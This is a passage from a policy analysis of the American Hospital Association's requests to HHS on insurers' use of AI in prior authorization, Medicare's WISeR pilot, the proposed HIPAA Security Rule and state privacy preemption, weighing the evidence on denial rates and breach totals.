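5. The insurer gives its decision within seven calendar days, or within 72 hours if the request is urgent.
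6. If the insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can appeal to the plan. If the plan upholds its denial, an outside reviewer examines the case.

After approving a nursing facility stay, an insurer may also use an algorithm's prediction to decide when to stop paying for it, and other software to check the bill. The AHA discussed denied requests and denied bills together, but a patient may never get treatment if the insurer denies the request, whereas a denied bill leaves the hospital unpaid for treatment it has already given.

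Prior authorization takes a lot of work even when the insurer approves the request. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on CMS’ Interoperability and Prior Authorization Proposed Rule* (2026) cites an AMA survey in which doctors and their staff completed about 40 requests per doctor each week, which took them nearly two working days. About a quarter of the doctors said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, though this reflects their own judgment of the cause. The AHA asked CMS to shorten the deadlines to 72 hours for standard requests and 24 hours for urgent ones.

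### The rules that already apply

In April 2023, CMS issued a rule on how Medicare Advantage plans may use prior authorization (CMS, 2023). KFF explains that plans may use it only to confirm a diagnosis or check that a service is medically necessary, and that they must follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. They may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. If the woman with the broken hip meets Medicare's criteria for nursing facility care, her plan can't deny it on the grounds that its software predicts that similar patients recover at home.

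Medicare Advantage plans must already have a clinician review a request before they deny it as medically unnecessary. Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), the reviewer must be a physician or another appropriate health professional with expertise in the relevant field. The AHA's request would therefore add little for these plans except the condition that the review be independent, but it could add much more for other insurers. The AHA did not mention this regulation in its letter to HHS.

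CMS addressed AI in a February 6, 2024 memo to plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. AAMC reported that plans may use algorithms to help them make decisions, but that an algorithm does not comply if it relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. For example, a plan may not use AI to refuse a hospital admission without considering factors specific to that patient.

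CMS also told plans to check that a tool does not worsen existing bias or introduce new bias before they start using it, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS issues AI guidance for Medicare Advantage plans*. The AHA told HHS that Medicare Advantage "regulations" require plans to keep their tools free of bias, but CMS said this in guidance, which has less legal force. The Biden administration had proposed a rule banning plans from discriminating against patients when they used AI in prior authorization. Patil and Graham, in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, explain that CMS later left this ban out of its final rule of April 4, 2025, along with a clearer definition of plans' internal criteria. RISE's *First look at the 2026 Medicare Advantage Final Rule* noted that CMS acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI. The general ban on discrimination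 in Section 1557 still applies to the plans.

CMS did adopt some protections in that rule. The American Hospital Association (2025) reported that plans must honor approvals they have already given and that patients can appeal a denial a plan makes during treatment. These protections would help the woman with the broken hip if her plan approved the nursing facility and then stopped paying after ten days. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) describes the next annual rule, from April 2026, as having a broad deregulatory agenda.

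Congress has considered bills that would go further. Patil and Graham describe one that would require a physician, not AI, to make every denial in Medicare Advantage. Another, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require plans to disclose information about their use of AI and report their decisions for each service. The House passed an earlier version unanimously in 2022, but there was concern about its cost, which the Congressional Budget Office had estimated at about $16 billion over ten years.

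Plans had to publish some figures on prior authorization in 2026, but the AHA complained in June that many had combined the figures so much that nobody could tell which services they were denying. Some had put them on hard-to-find pages of their websites. CMS is testing more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027, according to KFF.

### The AHA's evidence on denials

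The AHA wrote that insurers' use of AI had "exacerbated inappropriate denials." The most serious source it cites is an October 17, 2024, report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff examined how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay and found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing makes automation a plausible cause, but the company could also have tightened its criteria or received weaker requests. The AHA was fairly careful, writing that automated tools drove the increases "in part" and that insurers had "potentially" put financial gain ahead of medical need.

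The AHA's other figures are weaker evidence about AI:

- **70% of denied claims are eventually paid.** The AHA took this from Premier, a company that buys supplies on behalf of hospitals and was campaigning on their behalf against payment denials. The figure concerns bills, many of which insurers refuse because of a wrong code or a missing document. The AHA called the cost of these disputes "a complete waste," but some of the refusals may have led hospitals to correct real errors.
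- **62% of doctors think insurers' AI is increasing denials of necessary care.** This comes from an AMA survey and measures opinion. The AHA also told HHS that doctors are generally unaware when insurers use AI, so it is hard to see how most of them could know its effect.
- **Only 23% of plans tell doctors and hospitals how and when they use AI.** The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, surveyed insurers in 16 states. This supports the AHA's request for disclosure better than anything else in the letter. But the AHA did not say whether the other 77% included plans that do not use AI for prior authorization and so have nothing to disclose.

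The AHA also wrote, correctly, that patients and doctors who appeal denials in Medicare Advantage win over 80% of the time. KFF found this in every year from 2019 to 2024. The figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show that most denials are wrong.

### How many denials are wrong

In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly refused 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. The share of all denials that insurers reversed is therefore

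0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or about 9.3%.

People appealed about 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 of those appeals. They did not appeal the other 3.6 million or so, and the figures don't show how many of those denials were wrong.

Appeals probably succeed more often than they would if every denial were appealed, because a doctor with little time is more likely to appeal when the patient's records are strong and the treatment is important. However, some patients with good cases never appeal because they are too ill, don't know they can, or pay for the care themselves. The true share of wrong denials could therefore be well above 9.3% and well below 80.7%. For example, if a quarter of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong, about 31% of all denials would be wrong.

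A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The patient still had to wait, but the remedy in that case is a better form rather than a more careful clinician at the insurer.

The best way to avoid the selection effect is to review a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them. HHS's inspector general did this with 2019 denials in an April 2022 report, which the AHA cited elsewhere but not in its February letter. The reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same rate applied to 2024, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests. That number is large enough that the AHA could have made its case without the 80% figure.

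Differences between insurers suggest that appeals don't succeed only because people choose their strongest cases. At Kaiser, people appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals. At CVS Health, they appealed 19.9%, the highest share of any large insurer, and won more than 90%, according to California Insider. If the choice of cases were the only reason, the success rate should fall as people appeal a larger share of denials, but CVS had higher rates of both appeals and reversals. It reversed at least 18% of all its denials, compared with less than 1% at Kaiser. CVS may make more mistakes at first, or it may be more willing to correct them. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and reviewers may disagree less.

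Denial rates can mislead too. UnitedHealth refuses three times as large a share of requests as Elevance, but it requires approval much less often. Multiplying KFF's figures for each insurer gives the number of denials for every 100 people enrolled:

| Insurer | Requests per enrollee | Share refused | Denials per 100 enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
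| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

The first three insurers are almost identical by this measure, and Centene stands out. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will approve most of them and so appear generous.

KFF's data don't record whether insurers used AI in a decision, and the overall trend reveals little about AI's effect on denials. Insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. AI has not yet produced a steady rise across the industry, though it may have done so for particular services such as nursing care.

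### Whether a human reviewer is enough

An insurer can satisfy a rule requiring clinician review by having a doctor approve the software's recommendations without reading the files. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 with the help of a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, and that it checked claims only after patients had received care, so it did not prevent anyone's treatment. Patients sued, alleging that Cigna had not given their claims the individual medical review it owed them.

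The best-known lawsuit over Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off nursing care, and that it had an error rate of 90%. They based this rate on the share of appealed denials that were overturned, so it has the same selection problem as the AHA's 80% figure. UnitedHealth said that the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Reed Smith (2024), a law firm that advises insurers, noted that members had filed similar class actions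 against other Medicare Advantage companies.

In October 2025, the AHA proposed a more practical way to prevent superficial review, but it left the idea out of its later letter to HHS. In *AHA Comments on CMS WISeR Model* (2025), a letter to CMS about a Medicare pilot program, the AHA warned that medical review is often "little more than a check-the-box exercise." It proposed that CMS track how long reviewers spend on each denial the AI proposes, how many of the AI's recommendations they overturn, and whether they are qualified in the relevant specialty.

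These records would make a 1.2-second review easy to find, but less extreme cases are harder to interpret. If doctors overturn only 1% of the software's recommendations, the software may be very accurate or the doctors may be deferring to it. An insurer could find out by having a second doctor review a sample of the same files without seeing the software's recommendation. If the second doctor approved many requests that the first had refused, the first review was probably not independent. CMS could do this during audits for a few hundred cases at each plan, which would cost much less than reviewing every denial twice.

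Appeals are another safeguard. LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit nursing homes and other providers of care for older people, responded to HHS on the same day as the AHA. It also wanted a qualified professional to review the output of any tool that insurers use to deny care, and it added that patients and providers should be able to appeal decisions made by AI. Its members have a financial interest in this because they lose income when a plan ends a nursing stay early. Only 11.5% of denials are appealed, so a right to appeal mostly protects people who have the energy or help to use it. A good review before the denial also protects those who don't appeal.

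Disclosure would make both safeguards work better. A doctor who learns only that a request was "not medically necessary" has to guess what to send on appeal. If the insurer explained that its software had predicted a 12-day recovery without taking the patient's dementia into account, the doctor could address that mistake. CMS already requires Medicare Advantage plans to give a specific reason for each denial. The AHA wanted the plans to also disclose which inputs led to the algorithm's recommendation.

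### State laws on insurers' AI

Some states have already passed laws similar to what the AHA requests. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and it requires insurers' tools to consider the individual patient's circumstances. Arizona and Maryland passed laws in 2025 that also prohibit using AI as the sole basis for such a denial. Texas went further that year and barred automated systems from making these denials even in part.

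These laws leave large gaps because federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans or the health plans that large employers fund themselves. The California law therefore does not protect a worker in California whose employer funds its own plan, even if a well-known insurer handles the requests with the same software it uses for other customers. Only Congress could easily close that gap, so the AHA was right to address its request to Congress as well as to HHS.

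### The insurers' reply and their pledge

Insurers argue that prior authorization prevents unnecessary care and that technology makes it faster. They approve more than 90% of requests in full. A CVS Health spokesman said the company approves over 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, many of them instantly, and that its insurer Aetna requires approval for about half as many services as its nearest competitor. The 95% figure covers only "eligible" requests, which may explain why CVS was also among the insurers that refused more than 10% of requests.

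On June 23, 2025, the administration announced that insurers covering most Medicare Advantage members, among others, had voluntarily agreed to reform prior authorization. They promised to standardize electronic requests, require approval for fewer services and answer more requests in real time. They also said that medical professionals would continue to review every request denied on clinical grounds, a standard they said they already met. If they do meet it, the AHA's main request would require little change from insurers, but the pledge gives patients no way to enforce the standard if they don't.

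The American Hospital Association (2025) welcomed the pledge as potentially transformative. Five months later, it asked HHS for binding rules on AI. These positions are compatible because the pledge deals mainly with speed and volume, while the AHA's complaint was about who makes the decision. Faster processing could make superficial review more likely if an insurer judges its doctors by the number of files they finish.

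### Medicare's own AI pilot

Within days of celebrating the pledge, CMS announced more prior authorization in traditional Medicare. Yaver (2026) found this ironic in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. It covers 41 types of service that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators.

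Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A human clinician must review every denial, so WISeR already includes the AHA's central safeguard. But CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, as Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes. The AHA put the share at 10–20%.

Suppose a company earns 15% of the savings from requests it denies, and it reviews a request for a $1,000 injection. It gets nothing if it approves the injection, and $150 if it refuses and Medicare never pays. CMS takes the $150 back if the patient wins on appeal, which leaves the company no worse off than if it had approved the request. If patients successfully appealed one in ten wrong denials, the company would still earn an average of $135 from each. CMS also cuts payments to companies that score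 poorly on quality, and whether wrong denials are profitable will depend largely on the size of that penalty.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) supported WISeR's goal of reducing waste but wanted the companies to be paid a flat fee. It also objected that patients, unlike people in Medicare Advantage, could not formally appeal a refused request before treatment. Their doctors could only resubmit the request or discuss it with the company. The AHA asked CMS to delay the program by at least six months, publish quarterly results and add no states or services until an evaluation was complete. AHA members perform many of the procedures in question, so they lose income even when WISeR works as intended, but the objection to the payment formula is still convincing. The National Rural Health Association made a similar objection, comparing WISeR with an earlier Medicare program in which hospitals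 had spent considerable time and money appealing contractors' denials.

The delay would have been useful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records about the program and has published about 1,800 pages of them. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, summarized the first batch as showing widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. According to Hanson's account of the second batch, CMS challenged four of the six companies in the first three months:

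- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It was supposed to decide within three.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all by late February.
- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent out blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

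Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Most of these failures involved letters and websites, so they are weak evidence of how well the AI judged cases, but they could still harm patients. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

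The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October. Neprash and Barnett compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of services outside the program did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The records included people who were not on Medicare, so the effect on the patients WISeR covers may be larger than these figures suggest.

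The drop was largest in the first three months and then shrank. Delays could explain part of this. If every patient waited an extra month, hospitals would perform a third fewer procedures in the first quarter and the usual number in the second. But use was still lower in the second quarter, so some patients were probably going without the procedures or waiting even longer. Neprash said the study could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, researchers would need to follow the patients who did not get an injection and compare their pain, later surgery and use of painkillers with those of similar patients in other states.

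In June, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that federal health officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients described the trial, called WISeR, as full of red tape. In May, GAO concluded that CMS had effectively transferred authority over certain Medicare payment decisions to the companies involved and should have submitted the program to Congress before it took effect. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR in June, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that has kept the program running expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could try to add the ban to the bill that replaces it.

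## Cybersecurity duties for hospitals and their vendors

Sepsis alerts, note-writing assistants and insurers' algorithms all need patients' records, and each company that receives a copy is another possible target for hackers. The AHA asked HHS to withdraw a proposal that would tighten security rules for hospitals and their contractors. It also asked that AI vendors not covered by HIPAA meet the same standards as organizations that are.

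### The current Security Rule

HHS first published the HIPAA Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. It applies to electronic protected health information and binds covered entities, such as hospitals, and business associates, such as vendors that handle this information for them. They must keep the information confidential, protect it from improper changes, and make sure staff can get to it when needed. The last duty may matter most during a cyberattack, because a hospital that can't open its records may not know which drugs a patient is allergic to.

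Each organization must analyze the risks to its data and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Some specific measures are "required" and others are "addressable." Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, is addressable, so a hospital must assess whether it is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it is, the hospital must encrypt. If not, the hospital must write down why and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

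This flexibility made sense in 2003, when encryption was expensive and awkward for a small clinic, but it also made the rule harder to enforce. In a case about M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, a federal appeals court held that the rule requires "a mechanism" for encryption but sets no standard for how well it must work. The court thought even an agreement by employees to encrypt their portable devices might count.

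### What HHS proposed

HHS announced its proposal on December 27, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), would abolish the addressable category and make nearly every measure mandatory. The table compares it with the current rule and with HHS's cybersecurity performance goals, a voluntary list from January 2024 that the AHA supports. The list has ten "essential" goals for every health care organization and ten "enhanced" goals for those ready to go further.

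| Measure | Current rule | Voluntary goals | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Addressable | Essential | Required, with exceptions |
| Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) | Not named, but organizations must verify who is logging in | Essential | Required, with exceptions |
| Inventory of equipment and software | Implied by the duty to analyze risks | Enhanced | Required, with updates at least once a year |
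| Dividing the network so that an intruder can't reach all of it | Not named | Enhanced | Required |
| Checks on contractors | Written assurances | Essential | Written assurances, plus proof at least once a year |
| Recovery after an attack | Backup and recovery plans, no deadline | Planning, no deadline | Written procedures to restore critical systems within 72 hours |

The exceptions to the encryption requirement include older equipment that can't encrypt data, if the organization has a written plan to move the data elsewhere, and many medical devices the FDA has already authorized. Without these exceptions, a hospital might have to replace a working scanner because its software can't encrypt data.

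HHS wrote that HIPAA already protects PHI in the training data, prediction models and algorithm data that covered entities and business associates maintain, and it did not propose separate security rules for AI. Under the proposal, an organization would have to include in its inventory any AI software that handles PHI, including software it trains on PHI, and then consider which data each tool can access and who receives the output.

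A hospital using a note-writing assistant might document that audio of each visit goes to the vendor and then to another company's language model, and check whether either company keeps the audio to train models. HHS was concerned about training because generative models have reproduced personal information from their training data.

The AHA recommends something very close to this in its main argument. By asking HHS to withdraw the proposal, the AHA was also asking it to drop fairly detailed guidance on securing AI tools.

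### HHS's reasons and costs

HHS argued that many organizations were not following even the existing rule. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates. Only 14% of the covered entities had substantially completed the required risk analysis, and 94% had failed to manage their risks adequately. In a 2021 survey of health care security professionals, only half said their organizations encrypted data in transit across the whole organization, and 73% reported outdated operating systems. These figures are old and cover more than hospitals, so they are weak evidence of how well hospitals protect themselves in 2026.

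The harm to patients is a better reason. HHS described a trauma center that lost access to its electronic records for 25 days after a ransomware attack, in which hackers lock an organization's data and demand money to release it. It also cited a 2023 study of a medical center near an unaffiliated hospital that had been attacked. The medical center saw more ambulance arrivals, longer waits and more patients who left without being seen. A hospital that saves money on security therefore doesn't bear all the harm from an attack, which is a strong argument for making some measures mandatory.

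HHS proposed updating HIPAA after its advisory committee on health data recommended a stronger rule. MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections* reports that the proposal also followed recommendations from the department's inspector general. According to STAT News' *Hospitals, docs push back on proposed HIPAA security rule* (2025), patients and providers had long complained that HIPAA was ill-suited to protecting health data in the digital age. But health systems objected that the proposed changes would threaten medical practices' finances.

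HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Hospitals would pay only part of this. The estimate covers about 820,000 health care sites and insurers, of which fewer than 7,500 are hospitals, along with a million business associates and many employers that sponsor health plans.

Some of HHS's assumptions look too low. It allowed an average of two hours for a yearly audit of compliance with every part of the rule. A dentist's office might finish in that time, but a hospital with thousands of connected devices could not. If the average were 20 hours, the audits alone would cost about $4.4 billion a year instead of $437 million.

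HHS also calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7–16%. Its figures imply that a breach costs about $500 per person affected. At that rate, the rule would have to reduce the number of people affected by 13.6 million a year to cover its average annual cost of $6.8 billion. That is about a third of the people affected in 2022 but 5% of the AHA's total for 2024. The 2024 comparison makes the rule look better than it should, because most of that year's victims come from a single attack that is unlikely to have cost $500 per person.

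### The 72-hour deadline

The AHA called the deadline arbitrary and said hospitals could not meet it after a particularly complex attack. It also warned that they might have to bring systems back online before they had finished assessing the threat. For example, hackers who lock a hospital's medication records might also leave a hidden account behind. If the hospital restores the records on the third day without finding the account, the hackers can lock them again.

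HHS's text is narrower than the AHA's description of it. The 72 hours apply only to critical systems and data, and each organization would assess which of its systems are critical. A hospital would probably include medication records and lab results but not payroll. The text would also require organizations to "establish (and implement as needed) written procedures" for restoring these systems, so a hospital that had good procedures but needed five days could argue that it had complied. But OCR could read the same words as a firm deadline, so the AHA had reason to worry.

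The restoration clause has no exception for a hospital that is still looking for intruders. Another clause would require the hospital to eradicate the incident, for instance by removing malicious software. After a bad attack, a hospital might not be able to eradicate the incident and restore its systems within three days. Some of HHS's own examples support the AHA on this point. Besides the trauma center, HHS described a large health system that went 39 days without outpatient imaging after a 2020 attack, even though the malicious software never infected its main record system.

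The Healthcare Leadership Council, which represents executives from across the industry, also considered recovery within 72 hours infeasible because recovery time depends on the type of attack. HHS answered such objections in part by citing studies that suggest well-prepared organizations can recover almost in real time. The long outages may partly reflect poor preparation. HHS could keep the 72-hour target but give a hospital more time if the hospital documented why a restart would be unsafe and had a tested way to treat patients in the meantime.

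### Where breaches begin

The AHA also objected that the proposal puts the burden on hospitals, although most breaches reported to OCR came from the hacking of other organizations, including software and service companies. The claim about breaches is probably true, but it is weak evidence about hospitals' security. By HHS's estimates, hospitals are only about 0.4% of the organizations the rule covers. Even if each hospital were a hundred times as likely to have a breach as each other organization, more than 70% of breaches would still happen elsewhere. A fairer comparison would account for how many patients' records each organization holds.

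Under the proposal, business associates, like hospitals, would have to encrypt data, use multifactor authentication and plan for restoration within 72 hours. They would also have to tell a hospital within 24 hours of activating their emergency plans.

The AHA would have had a stronger case against the paperwork. Each year a hospital would need written proof from every business associate that the associate had the required technical safeguards. HHS assumed that collecting this proof would take the average covered entity 30 minutes, partly because the entity could send one email to all its contractors. For a hospital with 500 contractors, 30 minutes would allow less than four seconds per contractor, which is too short to read each reply.

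In February 2024, hackers attacked Change Healthcare, UnitedHealth's billing clearinghouse, with ransomware. Surveys by provider groups found that the attack affected the overwhelming majority of US providers. Hospitals could not have prevented it by improving their own security, so the AHA was right that rules for hospitals alone are not enough.

HIPAA already covered Change Healthcare when it suffered the largest health data breach in US history. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the hackers had entered through a server without multifactor authentication. The proposed rule that the AHA was asking HHS to withdraw would expressly require that safeguard.

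### How much one attack contributes

The American Hospital Association wrote that the number of people affected by health data breaches rose from 27 million in 2020 to 259 million in 2024. It cited only OCR's online database, which changes as organizations file and revise their reports. HHS's proposal gives these totals for breaches that affected at least 500 people:

| Year | Breaches | People affected |
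|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 302 | 12.2 million |
| 2019 | 408 | 38.7 million |
| 2020 | 656 | 37.6 million |
| 2021 | 609 | 37.2 million |
| 2022 | 626 | 41.7 million |

HHS's count of people affected by breaches in 2020 is about 10 million higher than the AHA's, possibly because the two sources assign some breaches to different years. If HHS's count is right, the number of people affected rose about sevenfold by 2024 rather than almost tenfold.

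UnitedHealth first estimated that the Change Healthcare attack had affected about a third of the population, which HHS put at 112 million people. UnitedHealth later raised the count to 192.7 million, or 74% of the AHA's total for 2024. Without that attack, the 2024 total would be about 66 million, which is less than twice HHS's figure for 2020. It would also be far below the 2023 total, which HHS put at more than 160 million and HIPAA Journal at 167 million. Breaches became much more harmful after 2022, but the AHA's two endpoints make the trend look steadier than it was. The totals also count some people more than once, because hackers can steal the same person's data from several organizations.

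In the payment section of its letter, the AHA wrote that cross-border hacking incidents had risen nearly tenfold since 2020. It seems to have confused the number of incidents with the number of people affected. HHS counted 656 large breaches of all kinds in 2020 and slightly fewer in 2022, so a tenfold rise in incidents by 2024 is very unlikely.

### AI vendors outside HIPAA

HIPAA can cover some of an AI company's data and not the rest. Suppose a company makes an app with an AI assistant for people with heart failure:

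| Situation | Does HIPAA bind the company? |
|---|---|
| A hospital hires the company to monitor patients after they go home | Yes, as a business associate |
| The company sends those patients' messages to another firm's language model | Yes, and the other firm is a business associate too |
| A patient downloads the app herself and has the hospital send it her records | Generally no |
| The hospital gives the company records after properly removing everything that identifies patients | Generally no |

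In the third case, the hospital has to protect the woman's lab results until it sends them. Once the company receives them, HIPAA generally stops protecting them. The company then doesn't have to meet the Security Rule's standards for her data, even if it stores the data on the same server as the records of the hospital's own patients. Other laws may still help her. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their users, and it requires many health apps to report breaches.

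This gap may soon affect more people. In November 2026, HHS finalized a separate update to HIPAA's privacy rule. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reported that HHS expects the update to get patients their records faster. More patients may then pass their records to AI tools that HIPAA doesn't cover.

The AHA also wanted these companies to be accountable for data they take from covered entities and business associates. Extending HIPAA-level duties to them is reasonable, because a stolen diagnosis does the same harm whichever company lost it. Congress would have to decide which HIPAA rules to extend, though. The security duties would suit a consumer app fairly well, but the privacy rule was written for providers and insurers, and it lets them use patients' information for treatment, payment and running their organizations without asking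 each time. Many people would not want to give a chatbot company that much freedom.

### Voluntary for hospitals, binding for vendors

The AHA wanted binding standards for vendors but opposed new mandatory ones for hospitals. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the current Security Rule already binds hospitals and would still do so if HHS withdrew the proposal. The AHA wanted vendors outside HIPAA to meet that same standard, and anything beyond it to be voluntary.

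The AHA's reasoning is harder to defend. It opposed mandatory requirements that treat hospitals "as if they were at fault for hackers' success in perpetrating a crime." A software company that loses data to hackers is also the victim of a crime, but the AHA still wanted the law to hold it accountable. Security rules can require precautions from both hospitals and vendors without blaming them for the crime, because patients can't take those precautions themselves. The AHA could more easily have argued that some hospitals can't afford the new measures and need money or more time.

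The voluntary standards the AHA prefers are sensible. The NIST framework sorts security work in any industry into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A hospital might use the framework to notice that it spends heavily on keeping hackers out but has never practiced restoring its records. HHS's performance goals are more specific and include encryption and multifactor authentication, so the AHA and HHS disagree mainly about whether hospitals should be required to adopt those measures.

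The AHA did not say how many hospitals have adopted the goals, a serious omission because its case depends on hospitals acting without a mandate. HHS wrote in the proposal that voluntary guidance had helped but was not "sufficiently instructive." Voluntary guidance also has to be kept up to date, and the EHR Association (2026) noted in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* that HHS last updated the main publications in another set of voluntary practices, 405(d), in 2023.

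A 2021 law falls between a mandate and a purely voluntary list. It requires OCR to consider, when deciding on penalties, whether an organization has followed recognized security practices for the previous year. This rewards hospitals that take precautions without punishing every hospital that falls short, but it may give little incentive to a hospital that doesn't expect an investigation.

### Delay until at least 2027

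HHS has neither withdrawn the proposal nor finished it. In August 2025 the Trump administration planned to complete the rule by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Health Data Rule Update Targeted for Finish in 2026* (2025). Opposition was broad. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, as Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reported, and insurers joined hospitals in opposing the rule. In a December 2025 letter published by AAFP (2025), the family physicians' association, a coalition of health care groups called for its immediate withdrawal.

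The AHA did not sign a similar letter that industry groups sent to President Trump and HHS, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained*. In the list of recommendations in its own February letter, the AHA asked HHS to withdraw "certain proposals" from the rule, but in the detailed section it asked HHS to withdraw the whole rule.

HHS later moved the date for final action to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Agencies use this category when they expect to take no action within the next 12 months, LeadingAge explains. In November the EHR Association was still urging OCR to fix the text. It complained that HHS would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, leaving organizations to guess how to comply.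 It preferred that HHS issue a second proposal rather than a final rule.

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thought in July that HHS was unlikely to abandon the effort and would most likely issue a substantially revised rule in July 2027. If HHS keeps to that date and the proposed 240-day timetable, most of the new duties would take effect around March 2028. Until then, the 2013 version remains in force and encryption is still addressable.

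## State privacy laws and addiction treatment records

The AHA asked HHS to work with Congress to make HIPAA the single privacy standard, replacing stricter state laws, and to remove the separate federal rules for addiction treatment records. It argued that the state laws and the addiction treatment rules hold back AI by limiting the data hospitals can use.

### When state law prevails

HIPAA overrides a state law only if the two are "contrary." The eCFR's *Preemption of State Law* defines this to mean that an organization can't comply with both, or that the state law is an obstacle to HIPAA's purposes. A contrary state law still applies if it fits an exception. The main exception protects state privacy laws that are "more stringent" than HIPAA's privacy rule, for example by forbidding a disclosure that HIPAA permits. Others cover the reporting of disease, child abuse, births and deaths,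 state audits of health plans, and laws that HHS has agreed to exempt, such as those needed to prevent fraud.

When a state law conflicts with HIPAA but protects patients more strictly, the state law prevails. HHS gives the example of a state law on HIV patients' information. A law can also be more stringent because it gives patients more rights. HHS's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* gives the example of a state law that lets people get copies of their own records sooner than HIPAA does.

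Hospitals have to work out for themselves which state laws are more stringent. HHS wrote in 2008 guidance that it would not decide this, because the exception applies without its approval. Two hospitals in the same state may therefore get different answers from their lawyers.

Most stricter state laws would still apply without the exception. If a state requires consent before a hospital shares a record and HIPAA doesn't, the hospital can obey both by getting consent, so the laws are not contrary. HHS calls a conflict between a stricter state law and the privacy rule "the unusual case." Deleting the exception therefore probably wouldn't give the AHA what it wants. Congress would have to forbid states from adding their own requirements.

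### Training a model in three states

Suppose a hospital system wants to build a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days of going home. It has records on 200,000 patients: 100,000 in a state that adds nothing to HIPAA, 60,000 in Minnesota and 40,000 in California.

In the first state, the system can probably use the records without patients' consent. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability* explains that HIPAA requires no explicit consent for health care operations. A hospital's efforts to improve its own care generally count as operations. If an outside company trains the model, the system needs a business associate agreement with that company. If the project is research meant to produce general knowledge, the system usually needs either patients' permission or a review board's waiver.

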